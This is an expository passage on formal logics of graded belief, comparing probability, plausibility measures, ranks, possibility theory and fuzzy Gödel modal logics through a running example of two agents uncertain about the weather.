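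James Joyce's 1998 argument is based on accuracy rather than betting. Joyce measures how far an agent's degrees are from the truth, counting true statements as 1 and false ones as 0. Ann's degrees for rain, hail and "rain or hail" are 0.25, 0.05 and 0.25. If we measure distance by adding the squares of the three errors, the probabilities 7/30, 1/30 and 8/30 are closer to the truth in every world. The total falls from 0.1275 to about 0.1267 if it is dry, and by the same amount if it is raining or hailing. Ann could therefore have improved her accuracy without knowing anything about the weather. Joyce proves that, given certain conditions on how we measure distance, any degrees that break the rules of probability can be improved in this way. Critics object that different acceptable measures lead to different replacements, so an agent who follows one measure may end up less accurate by another.

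### Epistemic probability models

To apply probability to several agents, we add it to the worlds and cells of ordinary epistemic logic. An epistemic probability model, as Pacuit and Yang (2025), in *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures*, define it, consists of

- a non-empty set of worlds;
- for each agent, a division of the worlds into cells;
- a collection of sets of worlds that have probabilities, which includes every cell;
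- for each agent a, a probability measure P_a on those sets, called the agent's prior.

The prior P_a describes agent a's opinion before the agent receives the information in its cell. At a world w where the agent's cell is C, its posterior for a set E is the conditional probability P_a(E ∩ C) / P_a(C). To evaluate formulas, we also need the usual valuation of the basic statements.

Let Ann and Ben share the prior 0.70 for dry, 0.25 for rain and 0.05 for hail. Ann's cell contains all three worlds, so her posteriors equal her priors. At the rain world Ben's cell is {rain, hail}, which has prior probability 0.30. His posterior for rain is therefore 0.25 / 0.30 = 5/6, and his posterior for hail is 0.05 / 0.30 = 1/6.

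| World | Ann's posteriors for dry, rain and hail | Ben's posteriors for dry, rain and hail |
|---|---|---|
| dry | 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 | 1, 0, 0 |
| rain (actual) | 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 | 0, 5/6, 1/6 |
| hail | 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 | 0, 5/6, 1/6 |

An agent p-believes a statement if the agent's posterior for it is at least p. At the rain world, Ben 0.8-believes that it is raining, since his posterior is 5/6, or about 0.83. He also 0.8-believes this at the hail world, where it is false. At the dry world he gives rain a probability of 0. So "Ben 0.8-believes that it is raining" is true in exactly the rain and hail worlds, and Ann gives this statement a probability of 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30.

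Ann also knows that Ben's probability for rain differs from her own, but not whether it is higher or lower. She assigns probability 0.70 to his being 0 and 0.30 to its being 5/6, so her expected value for it is 0.25, the same as her own probability for rain. Robert Aumann's agreement theorem limits such disagreement once the probabilities are common knowledge.

An agent has the same posterior throughout a cell, so agents know their own probabilities, just as agents in plausibility models know their own beliefs. When p is below 1, however, an agent can p-believe each of two statements without p-believing their conjunction.

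### A language of inequalities

Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo (1988), in *A logic for reasoning about probabilities*, designed a language for statements such as "the probability of E₁ is at least twice the probability of E₂". Fagin and Halpern (1994), in *Reasoning about knowledge and probability*, combined this kind of reasoning with knowledge. In the notation of Pacuit and Sack, in *Reasoning with Probabilities*, the language adds formulas of the form

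a₁P_i(φ₁) + … + aₙP_i(φₙ) ≥ r

to the language of knowledge, where i is an agent and a₁, …, aₙ and r are rational numbers. The formulas inside the brackets can themselves be about probabilities. Here are three formulas that are true at the rain world:

- P_Ann(rain) − 2P_Ann(hail) ≥ 0: Ann finds rain at least twice as likely as hail. The left-hand side is 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15.
- P_Ann(P_Ben(rain) ≥ 0.8) ≥ 0.3: Ann gives a probability of at least 0.3 to Ben's giving rain at least 0.8.
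- □_Ann(P_Ben(rain) ≥ 0.8 ∨ −P_Ben(rain) ≥ 0): Ann knows that Ben gives rain either at least 0.8 or nothing at all.

Each sum contains only one agent's probabilities, so no single inequality can express that Ben finds rain twice as likely as Ann does. We can only bound each agent's probability separately by fixed numbers, for instance by combining P_Ben(rain) ≥ 0.8 with −P_Ann(rain) ≥ −0.4 (that is, P_Ann(rain) ≤ 0.4).

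A purely ordinal language cannot express "twice as likely". Changing the common prior to 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15 leaves the sets of worlds in the same order, from least to most likely: hail, rain, rain or hail, dry, dry or hail, dry or rain. Ben still finds rain more likely than hail. Formulas that only compare how likely an agent finds two statements therefore keep their truth values. But for Ann, rain is now less than twice as likely as hail, when before it was five times as likely.

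An order can capture part of this difference if the models include more events. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin in another room. "Rain and heads" has a probability of 0.125 in both models, which is more than hail's 0.05 in the first and less than its 0.15 in the second. With enough coins, an agent can therefore express ratios by comparisons alone, but without them the agent needs the inequalities.

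We can use arithmetic to test whether a set of these inequalities is consistent. There are 2ⁿ ways for n basic statements to be true or false together. We give each combination an unknown probability of at least 0, require these probabilities to add up to 1, and check whether the inequalities have a solution. They have none if, for example, Ann must give rain at least 0.6, hail at least 0.5, and "rain and hail" 0. Pacuit and Sack explain that the axioms are complete because a proof in the logic can follow the steps of an algorithm for this check.

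Some logics use less expressive languages. Heifetz and Mongin (2018) deliberately chose one that cannot express addition directly. Their models are the type spaces of game theory, in which every agent has a probability measure at every state. If a language's only statements about probability have the form "Ann assigns φ probability at least r", no formula about Ann's own probabilities can express that rain is at least twice as likely as hail. Any such formula mentions only finitely many thresholds, so in some cases the probability of rain can drop from just above twice that of hail to just below it without any probability crossing a threshold.

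### Being confident of a value

*A Dual-Threshold Probabilistic Knowing Value Logic* (Wang, 2026) combines threshold statements about formulas with threshold statements about the values of terms. K_i^θ φ means that agent i gives φ a probability of at least θ, where θ can be any rational number from 0 to 1. Kv_i^η(t) means that agent i gives exactly one value of the term t a probability of at least η, where η must be above ½. A term is anything with a value, such as a password, an income bracket or the kind of weather.

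In the weather case, Kv_Ben^0.8(weather) is true in all three worlds, because Ben gives "dry" probability 1 at the dry world and "rain" probability 5/6 at the other two. So Ann is certain that Ben is at least 0.8 confident of some kind of weather, though she cannot tell which kind. Ann is 0.7 confident of "dry", although the weather is not dry. Wang's operator allows confidence in a false value, and in that respect it is closer to belief than to knowledge.

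The second operator is useful because it does not require us to name the value. The language can express that two terms have the same value, but that value may vary from world to world. An agent who is certain that two passwords are identical may have no idea what either is. Wang's example is an attacker who wants to find out a patient's disease. If the attacker assigns the three candidates probabilities of 0.62, 0.23 and 0.15, they are at least 0.6 confident of one of them. If the probabilities are 0.42, 0.37 and 0.21, no candidate is above ½.

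The last case also shows why η has to be above ½. At most one value can then qualify, because two values cannot both have a probability above ½. At a threshold of 0.4 only the first candidate would qualify, but at 0.35 the first two would, and "exactly one value" would become false. Lowering the threshold would then remove the agent's confidence in a value, when it should make confidence easier to reach.

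Wang's models assign each agent a probability measure at each world, without restricting how the measures at different worlds are related. The models have no cells, and an agent may be uncertain about its own probabilities. Despite the notation, K_i^1 φ implies neither φ nor K_i^1 K_i^1 φ. Wang proves completeness only for systems whose axioms depend on the finite set of formulas under study. It remains open whether a fixed list of axioms would suffice and what the complexity of the logic is.

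### Numbers that agents do not have

The most common objection to probability is that people seldom have such exact opinions. If Ann finds hail less plausible than rain, it does not follow that she gives hail a probability of 0.05 rather than 0.06. A single number also does not show whether it reflects ignorance or substantial knowledge. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sophia knows next to nothing about wine and gives probability ½ to the statement that a Schilcher, an Austrian speciality, is a white wine. She gives the same probability to heads on a coin that she knows to be fair.

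The usual reply is to represent an agent by a set of probability measures. Suppose Ann's set contains the measure with 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 for dry, rain and hail, and another with 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30. Her probability for hail then ranges from 0.05 to 0.30 and her probability for rain from 0.25 to 0.35. Because these ranges overlap, they do not show that she finds hail less likely, yet hail is less likely than rain on both measures. Halpern, in *Conditional Plausibility Measures and Bayesian Networks*, therefore recommends comparing statements measure by measure, so that A is at most as likely as B if its probability is no higher than B's on every measure in the set. If the measures disagree about whether hail or a post office strike is more likely, Ann has no view on the matter. Neither epistemic Gödel logic nor a ranking function allows this.

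This reply works well for comparisons, but it gives up part of what made probability attractive, because a set of measures doesn't always determine what to do. Ann should leave her seedlings uncovered on the first measure but cover them on the second, where the expected loss is $3. We need a further rule to settle such conflicts. The limits of the set, 0.05 and 0.30, are also as exact as the numbers they replaced.

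### Events with probability zero

A second objection concerns events that an agent has not ruled out but gives probability 0. Suppose the model also has a snow world, which is in Ann's cell and has prior probability 0. She then gives "it is not snowing" probability 1 but does not know it, so certainty in the sense of probability 1 is weaker than knowledge. If she learns that it is snowing, the formula for her new probabilities divides by 0. If Ben could recognise snow, his cell at the snow world would be {snow} and he would have no posterior there.

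We can avoid this with finitely many worlds by giving every world a positive probability. That does not work for Paul's height if it can be any real number in some range, because at most countably many separate possibilities can have positive probability.

Another reply, which goes back to Karl Popper and Bruno de Finetti, is to take conditional probabilities as basic. The modeller specifies P(A | B) directly for every B that an agent might learn, including those with probability 0. Lexicographic probabilities reach a similar result with a sequence of measures. Ann's first measure might cover dry, rain and hail as before, and her second might give snow 0.9 and a tornado 0.1. If she learns that there is either snow or a tornado, she uses the second measure. Her opinions have levels, like a plausibility order, with probabilities inside each level.

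### Plausibility measures

Replies like these have produced many kinds of degree, and it is natural to ask what they share. The most general answer comes from Friedman and Halpern (2013), in *Plausibility Measures*, a paper first published in 1995. They replace the numbers from 0 to 1 with any set of values that has a lowest value ⊥, a highest value ⊤ and a partial order, so that some values may be incomparable. A plausibility measure Pl gives each set of worlds one of these values in such a way that

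- Pl(∅) = ⊥, where ∅ is the empty set;
- Pl(W) = ⊤, where W is the set of all worlds;
- if A is a subset of B, then Pl(A) ≤ Pl(B).

The definition contains no addition. A rule of combination, written ⊕, exists if the values of two sets with no world in common always determine the value of their union. Friedman and Halpern show that there is a well-behaved rule of this kind exactly when swapping such sets for others that are at least as plausible never makes the union less plausible. A second rule, ⊗, combines conditional values, so that

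Pl(A ∩ B) = Pl(A | B) ⊗ Pl(B).

For probability, ⊕ is addition and ⊗ is multiplication. For possibility measures, which run from 0 to 1, ⊕ is the maximum and ⊗ can be either the minimum or multiplication. For ranks, ⊕ is the minimum and ⊗ is addition, and the order is reversed, so rank 0 is the highest value. Halpern explains the rules for ranks by treating rank k as a probability of about εᵏ, where ε is tiny. In a sum such as ε + ε³, the second term is negligible, so only the lower rank matters. Multiplying ε by ε² gives ε³, so the ranks add.

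In the weather case, let dry, rain and hail have ranks 0, 1 and 3, as before, and possibilities 1, 0.5 and 0.1. Ben's values are those at the rain world.

| Scale | Ann, rain | Ann, hail | Ann, rain or hail | Ben, rain | Ben, hail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 5/6 | 1/6 |
| Rank | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Possibility, ⊗ = minimum | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Possibility, ⊗ = multiplication | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |

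In each row, combining Ben's value for hail with Ann's value for "rain or hail" using ⊗ gives Ann's value for hail. With probabilities this is 1/6 × 0.30 = 0.05, and with ranks it is 2 + 1 = 3.

Some plausibility measures, such as the belief functions of Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer, have no rule ⊕. Belief functions measure how strongly an agent's evidence supports a statement. Sophia has no evidence that a Schilcher is red and none that it is white, so "red" and "white" both get 0. She is certain that it is one or the other, so "red or white" gets 1. The empty set also gets 0, but its union with "red" is just "red", which gets 0. The values of two disjoint sets therefore do not always determine the value of their union.

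### Plausibility measures for several agents

In *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems. Part I*, Friedman and Halpern combine these measures with knowledge. Their structures have worlds, a valuation and an accessibility relation for each agent, as usual. Each agent also has a plausibility measure at each world, defined on some set of worlds. An agent believes φ if the agent knows that φ is more plausible than ¬φ.

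The word "knows" matters because the measure can vary within a cell. Friedman and Halpern give the example of Alice, who is unsure whether summers in San Francisco are normally dry. They are in some of the worlds she considers possible and not in others. She believes that it is dry only if dry weather is more plausible than not in all the worlds she considers possible. Neither an epistemic probability model with one prior for each agent nor a plausibility order that stays the same throughout a cell can represent this doubt directly.

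Another of their examples shows why partial orders are useful. An engineer tests a circuit with five components and gets the wrong output. Either X1 is faulty, or X2 and O1 both are, or X2 and A2 both are. If the engineer assumes that all parts fail equally often, one fault is more plausible than two, so the engineer believes X1 is faulty. Without that assumption, the engineer can only say that a set of faults is less plausible than any smaller set it contains. None of the three explanations contains another, so the engineer does not choose between them. Friedman and Halpern point out that neither ranks nor possibility measures can represent this second ordering, because they make any two sets of faults comparable.

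### What the generality gains and leaves open

A theorem about plausibility measures holds for every scale that meets its conditions, and its proof shows which conditions the result depends on. Halpern, for instance, finds conditions under which we can represent an agent's degrees of plausibility by a Bayesian network, a diagram of which facts bear directly on which others. Probabilities, ranks, possibility measures and sets of probabilities all meet these conditions, so one proof covers all four. Friedman and Halpern use the same method to find what conditions an agent's degrees must meet for beliefs to be closed under conjunction, and Pacuit and Yang use it for agreement theorems.

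However, the definition determines very little by itself. The last two rows of the table start from the same possibilities but give Ben different degrees for hail. If ⊗ is the minimum, hail is no more plausible for Ben than for Ann, although he has ruled out dry weather. If ⊗ is multiplication, hail is twice as plausible for him as for her. Both rules are coherent in Friedman and Halpern's sense, since both keep rain more plausible than hail. Coherence fixes the order of statements given any one piece of information, but not how degrees given different information compare.

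The definition does not determine what a high value means. On a scale with only the values ⊥ and ⊤, we can give ⊤ to every set that contains at least one world of Ann's cell, so that Pl agrees with ◇_Ann, or only to sets that contain the whole cell, so that Pl agrees with □_Ann. Both are plausibility measures, but the first represents what Ann cannot rule out and the second what she knows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, rational degrees of belief should satisfy the three conditions, but it is doubtful that rationality requires nothing more, and the resulting epistemology is "very thin".

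## Does the degree measure vagueness or uncertainty?

Probabilities, ranks and possibility measures all let Ann find hail less plausible than rain. Epistemic Gödel logic does not, although Bílková and colleagues introduce it with this comparison. Its degrees come from how true a statement is in each world, whereas the other accounts assign degrees to the worlds themselves.

### Why hail comes out as plausible as rain

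When accessibility is crisp, ◇_Ann hail and ◇_Ann rain are both 1, because Ann's cell contains the hail world and a rain world. For any two-valued statement φ, ◇_Ann φ is also either 0 or 1, because it is the supremum of a set that contains only 0s and 1s.

If φ and ψ only ever have the values 0 and 1, then so do ~φ, φ ∧ ψ, φ → ψ and □_a φ. So if every basic statement in a model is two-valued, every formula is too, however long it is and however many agents it mentions, and the model is an ordinary S5 model. Rounding makes no difference, because every value set contains 0 and 1. All the grading in epistemic Gödel logic therefore comes from vague statements.

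Ann doubts whether it is hailing at all. We can't represent that doubt by lowering the value of "it is hailing" at the hail world to 0.4, because that would describe a milder kind of hail.

This logic does reflect uncertainty, in the gap between the values of □ and ◇. For "the weather is rough", the gap is narrower for Ben than for Ann because he knows more, and there would be no gap for someone who could see the rain. But the two values don't show which of the remaining worlds the agent finds more plausible. If the agent is unsure about a two-valued statement, they are always 0 and 1.

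### Degrees of truth and degrees of belief

Didier Dubois and Henri Prade have long objected to treating degrees of belief as degrees of truth. In fuzzy logic, the truth degrees of φ and ψ determine the truth degree of "φ and ψ", but degrees of belief don't work this way. Suppose Ann believes to degree ½ that a coin has landed heads and to degree ½ that it has landed tails. She should believe "heads and heads" to degree ½ and "heads and tails" to degree 0, although the parts have degree ½ in both cases.

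Dubois and Prade argue in *Possibility theory, probability theory and multiple-valued logics* that if we compute the degree of belief in a compound statement from the degrees of belief in its parts, the degrees at worst reduce to true and false, and at best can express very little. This can be seen in a simple case, where an agent's degree for "A and B" is always the lower of its degrees for A and B, and its degree for "A or B" is always the higher.

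1. "A and not A" is impossible, so its degree is 0. Either A or its negation must therefore have degree 0.
2. "A or not A" is certain, so its degree is 1. Either A or its negation must therefore have degree 1.
3. So one of the two has degree 1 and the other has degree 0, and the agent has no doubts about anything.

In *A Crash Course on Generalized Possibilistic Logic*, Dubois and Prade (2018) raise a related objection to three-valued logics in which the middle value, ½, means "unknown". They point out that "unknown" describes what someone knows about a statement, so it does not belong on a scale between "true" and "false". In Stephen Kleene's three-valued logic, "p or not p" has the value ½ when p does, yet someone who knows nothing about p still knows that "p or not p" is true.

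The same complaint applies to how Bílková and colleagues represent Ann's confusion about whether the birthday party is on Saturday (s) or Sunday (~s). They give s the value ½ in every world open to her. Then s ∨ ~s also has the value ½ in all of them, and so does □(s ∨ ~s). In this model, Ann therefore only half knows that the party is on Saturday or Sunday, although this is the one thing she does know about its date. If the model instead has one world where the party is on Saturday and another where it is on Sunday, □(s ∨ ~s) has the value 1.

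The Czech logician Petr Hájek and his colleagues answered the general objection by distinguishing two statements. On their approach, "it is hailing" can remain simply true or false, while "hail is plausible" naturally holds to a degree. Its truth degree is the agent's degree of plausibility for hail. We can then use fuzzy logic to combine statements about plausibility without having to compute the plausibility of "φ and ψ" from the plausibilities of φ and ψ.

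Epistemic Gödel logic has this structure. For example, ◇_Ann hail and ◇_Ann ~hail both have the value 1, but ◇_Ann(hail ∧ ~hail) is 0, while ◇_Ann(hail ∧ hail) is 1. No function of the two plausibilities could give both results, since ◇_Ann φ depends on the value of φ in every world of the cell. Each operator has one exception: ◇_Ann(φ ∨ ψ) is always the higher of ◇_Ann φ and ◇_Ann ψ, and □_Ann(φ ∧ ψ) is always the lower of □_Ann φ and □_Ann ψ.

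I find no way round this reply as far as the logic itself is concerned.

The objection still applies to models that use truth values to represent an agent's doubts, as in the party example. Under the reply, hail is also still as plausible as rain. "Hail is plausible" could hold to an intermediate degree, but it never does when accessibility is crisp.

### Grading accessibility

An obvious repair is to let worlds be open to an agent to a degree. If R_a(w, v) is the degree to which v is open to agent a at w, the clauses become:

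- ◇_a φ at w is the supremum, over all worlds v, of the lower of R_a(w, v) and the value of φ at v;
- □_a φ at w is the infimum, over all worlds v, of R_a(w, v) → (the value of φ at v), where → is Gödel implication.

If every R_a(w, v) is 0 or 1, these clauses give the same values as before. Now suppose Ann is at the rain world, and from there the dry world is open to her to degree 1, the rain world to degree 0.5 and the hail world to degree 0.2.

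| World | Degree to which it is open | Contribution to ◇_Ann hail | Contribution to □_Ann ~hail |
|---|---|---|---|
| dry | 1 | 0 | 1 → 1 = 1 |
| rain | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 → 1 = 1 |
| hail | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 → 0 = 0 |
| Result | | 0.2 (highest) | 0 (lowest) |

Hail now has plausibility 0.2 and rain has 0.5, as we wanted. But the two ways to express how certain Ann is that it is not hailing no longer have the same value. □_Ann ~hail is 0, while ~◇_Ann hail is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

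The formulas □_Ann ~hail and ~◇_Ann hail can differ in value because they treat counterexamples differently. Gödel implication gives x → 0 the value 0 for every positive x, so a hail world that is open to Ann even to degree 0.001 reduces □_Ann ~hail to 0. For two-valued statements, □ therefore takes only the values 0 and 1. The formula ~◇_Ann hail subtracts the degree of the counterexample from 1, so an implausible counterexample lowers its value only slightly.

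□_Ann safe can also be greater than ~◇_Ann ~safe. Let "the roads are safe" have the values 1, 0.5 and 0.2 at the dry, rain and hail worlds. These values equal the degrees to which the worlds are accessible to Ann, so every implication has the value 1, and □_Ann safe is 1. But "the roads are not safe" has the values 0, 0.5 and 0.8, so ◇_Ann ~safe is 0.5, and ~◇_Ann ~safe is 0.5. Bílková and colleagues use a statement of this kind to prove that □p and ~◇~p always agree if and only if accessibility is crisp.

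For two-valued statements, ~◇~ is the better measure of certainty, and it matches one from possibility theory. That theory starts from a possibility distribution π, which gives each world a number from 0 to 1. Dubois, Prade and Schockaert (2017), in *Generalized Possibilistic Logic*, explain the numbers in terms of surprise, an idea they trace to the economist G. L. S. Shackle: the lower π(w), the more it would surprise the agent to find that w is the actual world. The distribution yields two measures:

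- the possibility of a statement, Π(φ), is the highest value of π among the worlds where φ is true;
- its necessity, N(φ), is 1 − Π(¬φ), so a statement is certain to the extent that its negation would be surprising.

Suppose π is 1 for dry weather, 0.5 for rain and 0.2 for hail. Then "it is not hailing" has necessity 0.8, and "it is dry" has necessity 0.5. Rain has possibility 0.5 and necessity 0. These degrees measure only uncertainty, since every statement is either true or false in each world.

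A different clause for □ would keep the two notions of certainty in agreement. Bou, Esteva and Godo revisit a 1994 logic by Hájek and colleagues for possibilistic reasoning with many truth values in *On possibilistic modal logics defined over MTL-chains*. In that logic, each world contributes to □φ either the value of φ there or 1 minus the possibility of the world, whichever is higher. The hail world then contributes 0.8 to □_Ann ~hail instead of 0.

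### Why graded accessibility suits belief better than knowledge

The graded model of Ann violates the law that an agent knows only what is true, because □_Ann safe has the value 1 at the rain world, where the roads are safe only to degree 0.5. Restoring the law requires every world to be open from itself to degree 1. Then whatever is true is entirely plausible, so ◇_Ann hail has to be 1 at the hail world.

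The other conditions on knowledge don't rule out grading. The degrees in this table satisfy the graded versions of reflexivity, symmetry and transitivity:

| Actual weather | Ann's plausibility for dry | For rain | For hail |
|---|---|---|---|
| dry | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| rain | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| hail | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |

But Ann has no window, and she has the same evidence in all three worlds, so it is hard to see how hail could be entirely plausible to her when it is hailing and hardly plausible when it is not. The numbers make more sense as measures of how similar two worlds are, or how easily Ann could mistake one for the other. Such measures are useful, but they don't represent her opinion about the weather.

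If we require Ann's degrees to be the same whichever world is actual, we can replace the relation with a single possibility distribution π. Rodriguez, Tuyt and colleagues (2022) take this approach in *Simplified Kripke Semantics for K45-Like Gödel Modal Logics and Its Axiomatic Extensions*, which supplied a test for validity in Gödel logics of belief. They note that the laws of knowledge hold in such a model exactly when π is 1 at every world. Requiring those laws therefore removes all the grading, so hail is again as plausible as rain.

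Their models therefore represent belief. They satisfy introspection but not the law of truth, like K45 in the two-valued case. With the distribution 1, 0.5 and 0.2, ◇_Ann hail is 0.2 at every world, including the hail world. This is appropriate for belief, because an agent can find a true statement implausible. If some world has possibility 1, or the possibilities come arbitrarily close to 1, the model also satisfies the law that rules out contradictory beliefs.

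Rodriguez and colleagues use one distribution instead of a relation, and prove that the same formulas are valid in their models as in all models whose graded relations are transitive and Euclidean. They also give complete axioms. Hájek had left open the problem of finding axioms for fuzzy logics more generally. One difficulty, according to *Epistemic BL-Algebras* (Busaniche, Cordero and Rodriguez, 2018), is that agents in his general models need not believe the consequences of their beliefs. In the Gödel case, agents always believe these consequences.

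On two-valued statements, ◇ in these models is exactly a possibility measure. □ is not a necessity measure, for the reason we saw with hail, and Rodriguez and colleagues left adding the negation ~ to later work.

### One number for two things

Possibilistic Gödel models allow both vagueness and uncertainty but combine them in a single number. For example, "the weather is rough" has the values 0, 0.4 and 0.9 at the dry, rain and hail worlds, whose plausibilities for Ann are 1, 0.5 and 0.2. Each world contributes the lower of its plausibility and its value, which gives 0, 0.4 and 0.2. The highest of these is 0.4, so ◇_Ann rough is 0.4. This number comes from how rough rainy weather is. If the plausibility of the rain world were 0.3 instead, the result would be 0.3 and would come from Ann's doubts about rain.

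Taking the lower of 0.5 and 0.4 means comparing how plausible rain is with how rough it is. Ann may have firm views on both without having any view on which is greater. Yet the comparison affects the result. If we raise the roughness of rain from 0.4 to 0.6, which leaves the order of the three kinds of weather unchanged, ◇_Ann rough rises to 0.5 and now equals ◇_Ann rain, where before it was lower. Rodriguez and colleagues have a rescaling lemma like the one for epistemic Gödel logic, but it applies the same rescaling to truth degrees and possibilities. The models therefore require a common scale for the two, which is a stronger assumption than an order of the values on each scale.

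Lawry combines vagueness and uncertainty differently, by placing a probability distribution over models with three truth values. The models represent borderline cases of "tall", and the distribution represents the agent's uncertainty. The separation is not absolute, because Lawry also gives conditions under which the resulting degrees combine by minimum and maximum, as fuzzy truth degrees do.

### Two-layer logics

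Two-layer logics make this distinction in their syntax. The inner layer contains statements about events, such as "it is hailing". An operator B turns an inner statement φ into the outer statement Bφ, whose value is the agent's degree of belief in φ. Only outer statements combine by the rules of fuzzy logic.

*Qualitative reasoning in a two-layered framework* (Bílková, Frittella and colleagues, 2022) uses classical logic for the inner layer and Gödel logic for the outer one. B hail can therefore have the value 0.2 even though "it is hailing" is always true or false. The formula ¬△(B rain → B hail) has the value 1 exactly when the agent finds rain more likely than hail. In the basic version, B can be almost any measure on which a set of worlds never has a lower degree than any of its subsets. Further axioms restrict B to the comparisons that belief functions or probabilities allow.

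These logics can represent Hájek's idea without vague events, but they don't exclude them. In *Extending possibilistic logic over Gödel logic*, Dellunde, Godo and Marchioni (2011) put Gödel logic in the inner layer as well and offer several notions of necessity for vague statements.

The drawback is that B applies only to inner statements, so these languages have no formula for a belief about a belief. Bílková and colleagues defend this restriction by pointing out that comparisons of comparisons are cumbersome and rare in ordinary speech. That is a fair point about one agent, who seldom has reason to say that one comparison is likelier than another, but it is much weaker for several agents. For example, "Ann doubts that Ben finds rain likelier than hail" is an ordinary sentence that needs one belief inside another.

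Generalised possibilistic logic also has two layers, but it has no truth degrees. Its basic formulas have the form N_λ(φ), meaning that φ is certain to at least degree λ, with λ taken from a finite scale. Each formula is either true or false of a possibility distribution, so classical logic is enough to combine them. If the scale goes up in steps of 0.1, N_0.8(¬hail) is true of Ann's distribution and N_0.9(¬hail) is false.

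This shows that degrees of belief do not require degrees of truth, though Gödel logic is more convenient for comparisons. To express that Ann is more certain of φ than of ψ, Dubois and colleagues need a disjunction with one part, N_λ(φ) ∧ ¬N_λ(ψ), for each positive level λ, so a scale with ten positive levels requires ten parts. In the two-layer Gödel logic, one implication expresses the same comparison.

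Dubois and colleagues intend their logic for reasoning about someone else's beliefs. Ann knows that Ben knows whether it is dry, but not which answer he would give. Her information about him is

N_1(dry) ∨ N_1(¬dry),

without either half on its own. Older versions of possibilistic logic did not allow such disjunctions. They would make little sense for Ann's own beliefs, since if she is aware of what she believes, she can tell which half is true. The logic also distinguishes knowing that Ben is ignorant about the weather from not knowing whether he is.

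Even so, Ann is reasoning with the formula and does not appear in it. The language cannot express what Ben thinks about her.

### Several agents with graded beliefs

In 2018 Dubois and Prade listed the extension to nested beliefs of several agents as unexplored. Earlier work had attached agents' names to possibilistic formulas, which shows who believes a statement and how firmly but does not represent what agents believe about one another. *Graded Distributed Belief* (2025) extends graded belief bases, which are collections of statements that an agent believes with various strengths, to several agents and nested beliefs. Its models derive graded accessibility for individuals and groups from these bases.

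For two-valued statements, possibility theory can express graded beliefs about graded beliefs, as ranks and probabilities already could. Vague statements are harder to include. Epistemic Gödel logic allows several agents and nesting, but its accessibility relation is crisp, so it cannot represent hail as less plausible than rain. The possibilistic models of Rodriguez and colleagues can, but only for one agent.

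To add Ben to such a model, we must give him a distribution for each of his cells. If he had a single distribution over all the worlds, his opinions would be the same whatever the weather, and Ann could not be uncertain about them. Suppose he gives the dry world 1 when it is dry, and otherwise gives rain 1 and hail 0.4. Then ◇_Ben hail is 0 at the dry world and 0.4 at the other two.

Ann's distribution is still 1, 0.5 and 0.2, so the three worlds contribute 0, 0.4 and 0.2 to ◇_Ann ◇_Ben hail. Its value is the largest of these, 0.4. The 0.4 from the rain world is the lower of Ann's degree for rain, 0.5, and Ben's degree for hail, 0.4. This calculation makes sense only if Ann's and Ben's degrees are on the same scale.

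## Do several weak possibilities add up?

Suppose the weather case now has seven worlds instead of three. Ann, still without a window, distinguishes dry weather from six kinds of wet weather: drizzle, rain, sleet, snow, hail and thunderstorms. She gives dry weather the degree 0.4 and each kind of wet weather 0.1. How she works out the degree of an "or" statement determines whether she finds dry or wet weather more plausible.

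If her degrees are probabilities, she adds them, so wet weather gets 0.6 and is more plausible than dry weather. If the degree of "φ or ψ" is instead the higher of the degrees of φ and ψ, wet weather gets only 0.1 and is less plausible. Possibility measures, ranks and ◇ in epistemic Gödel logic follow this maximum rule. A possibility measure must give some world the degree 1, so strictly dry weather should get 1 and each of the others 0.25, but this doesn't change the order.

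The rule also affects what Ann believes about Ben. Ben can still hear whether something is falling, so "Ben knows that it is not dry" is true in exactly the six wet worlds. Suppose Ann believes whatever she finds more plausible than its negation. If plausibilities are added, she believes Ben knows that it is not dry, but if the maximum is used, she believes he knows that it is dry.

### Best cases and totals

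The maximum rule makes a statement as plausible as the most plausible world in which it is true, so Ann compares dry weather only with its most plausible single alternative. This works if she has to name one kind of weather, and dry weather is then the best answer under both rules. But the comparison is wrong for an even-money bet that it is dry, which she would lose six times in ten if her probabilities are accurate.

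An advantage of using the maximum is that she only has to put the seven worlds in order, and this settles how she compares any two statements. With addition, the order is not enough. If dry weather had probability 0.7 and each kind of wet weather 0.05, the worlds would be in the same order as before, but dry weather would now be more probable than wet.

The two rules agree when the steps between levels are large. Suppose dry weather has rank 0 and each of the six wet worlds has rank 1, and we read rank 1 as a probability ε times that of rank 0. The wet worlds together have 6ε times the probability of the dry world, so dry weather is more plausible under both rules if ε is below 1/6. In Ann's case ε is ¼, which is too large. The maximum is therefore a good approximation when an engineer compares a common fault with six faults that are each a thousand times rarer, but a poor one when there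 are many alternatives, each only somewhat less plausible than the favourite.

### When beliefs combine

The maximum has a second advantage. If Ann believes φ and believes ψ, it seems she should also believe "φ and ψ". Probability does not guarantee this when believing a statement means finding it more probable than its negation. Suppose there are only three worlds, dry, rain and hail, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Ann believes that it is not raining and that it is not hailing, since each has probability 0.7. But she also believes that it is raining or hailing, since that has probability 0.6. These three beliefs cannot all be true.

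Friedman and Halpern identify exactly what a plausibility measure must satisfy to avoid this. Let A, B and C be sets of worlds, no two of which have a world in common. The condition is:

if Pl(A ∪ B) > Pl(C) and Pl(A ∪ C) > Pl(B), then Pl(A) > Pl(B ∪ C).

Suppose φ is true in A and B, and ψ is true in A and C. Then ¬φ is true in C, ¬ψ is true in B, and "φ and ψ" is true only in A. So the condition means that if φ and ψ are each more plausible than their negations, their conjunction is more plausible than its negation. In the example, where A is {dry}, B is {rain} and C is {hail}, both inequalities in the "if" part hold because 0.7 is greater than 0.3, but the conclusion fails because 0.4 is less than 0.6.

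Any measure that gives a union of two sets the plausibility of the more plausible one meets the condition. Suppose the conclusion failed, so that A was no more plausible than B ∪ C. Then A is no more plausible than the more plausible of B and C. If that is B, then neither A nor C is more plausible than B, so A ∪ C isn't either, which contradicts the second inequality. If it is C, then A ∪ B is no more plausible than C, which contradicts the first.

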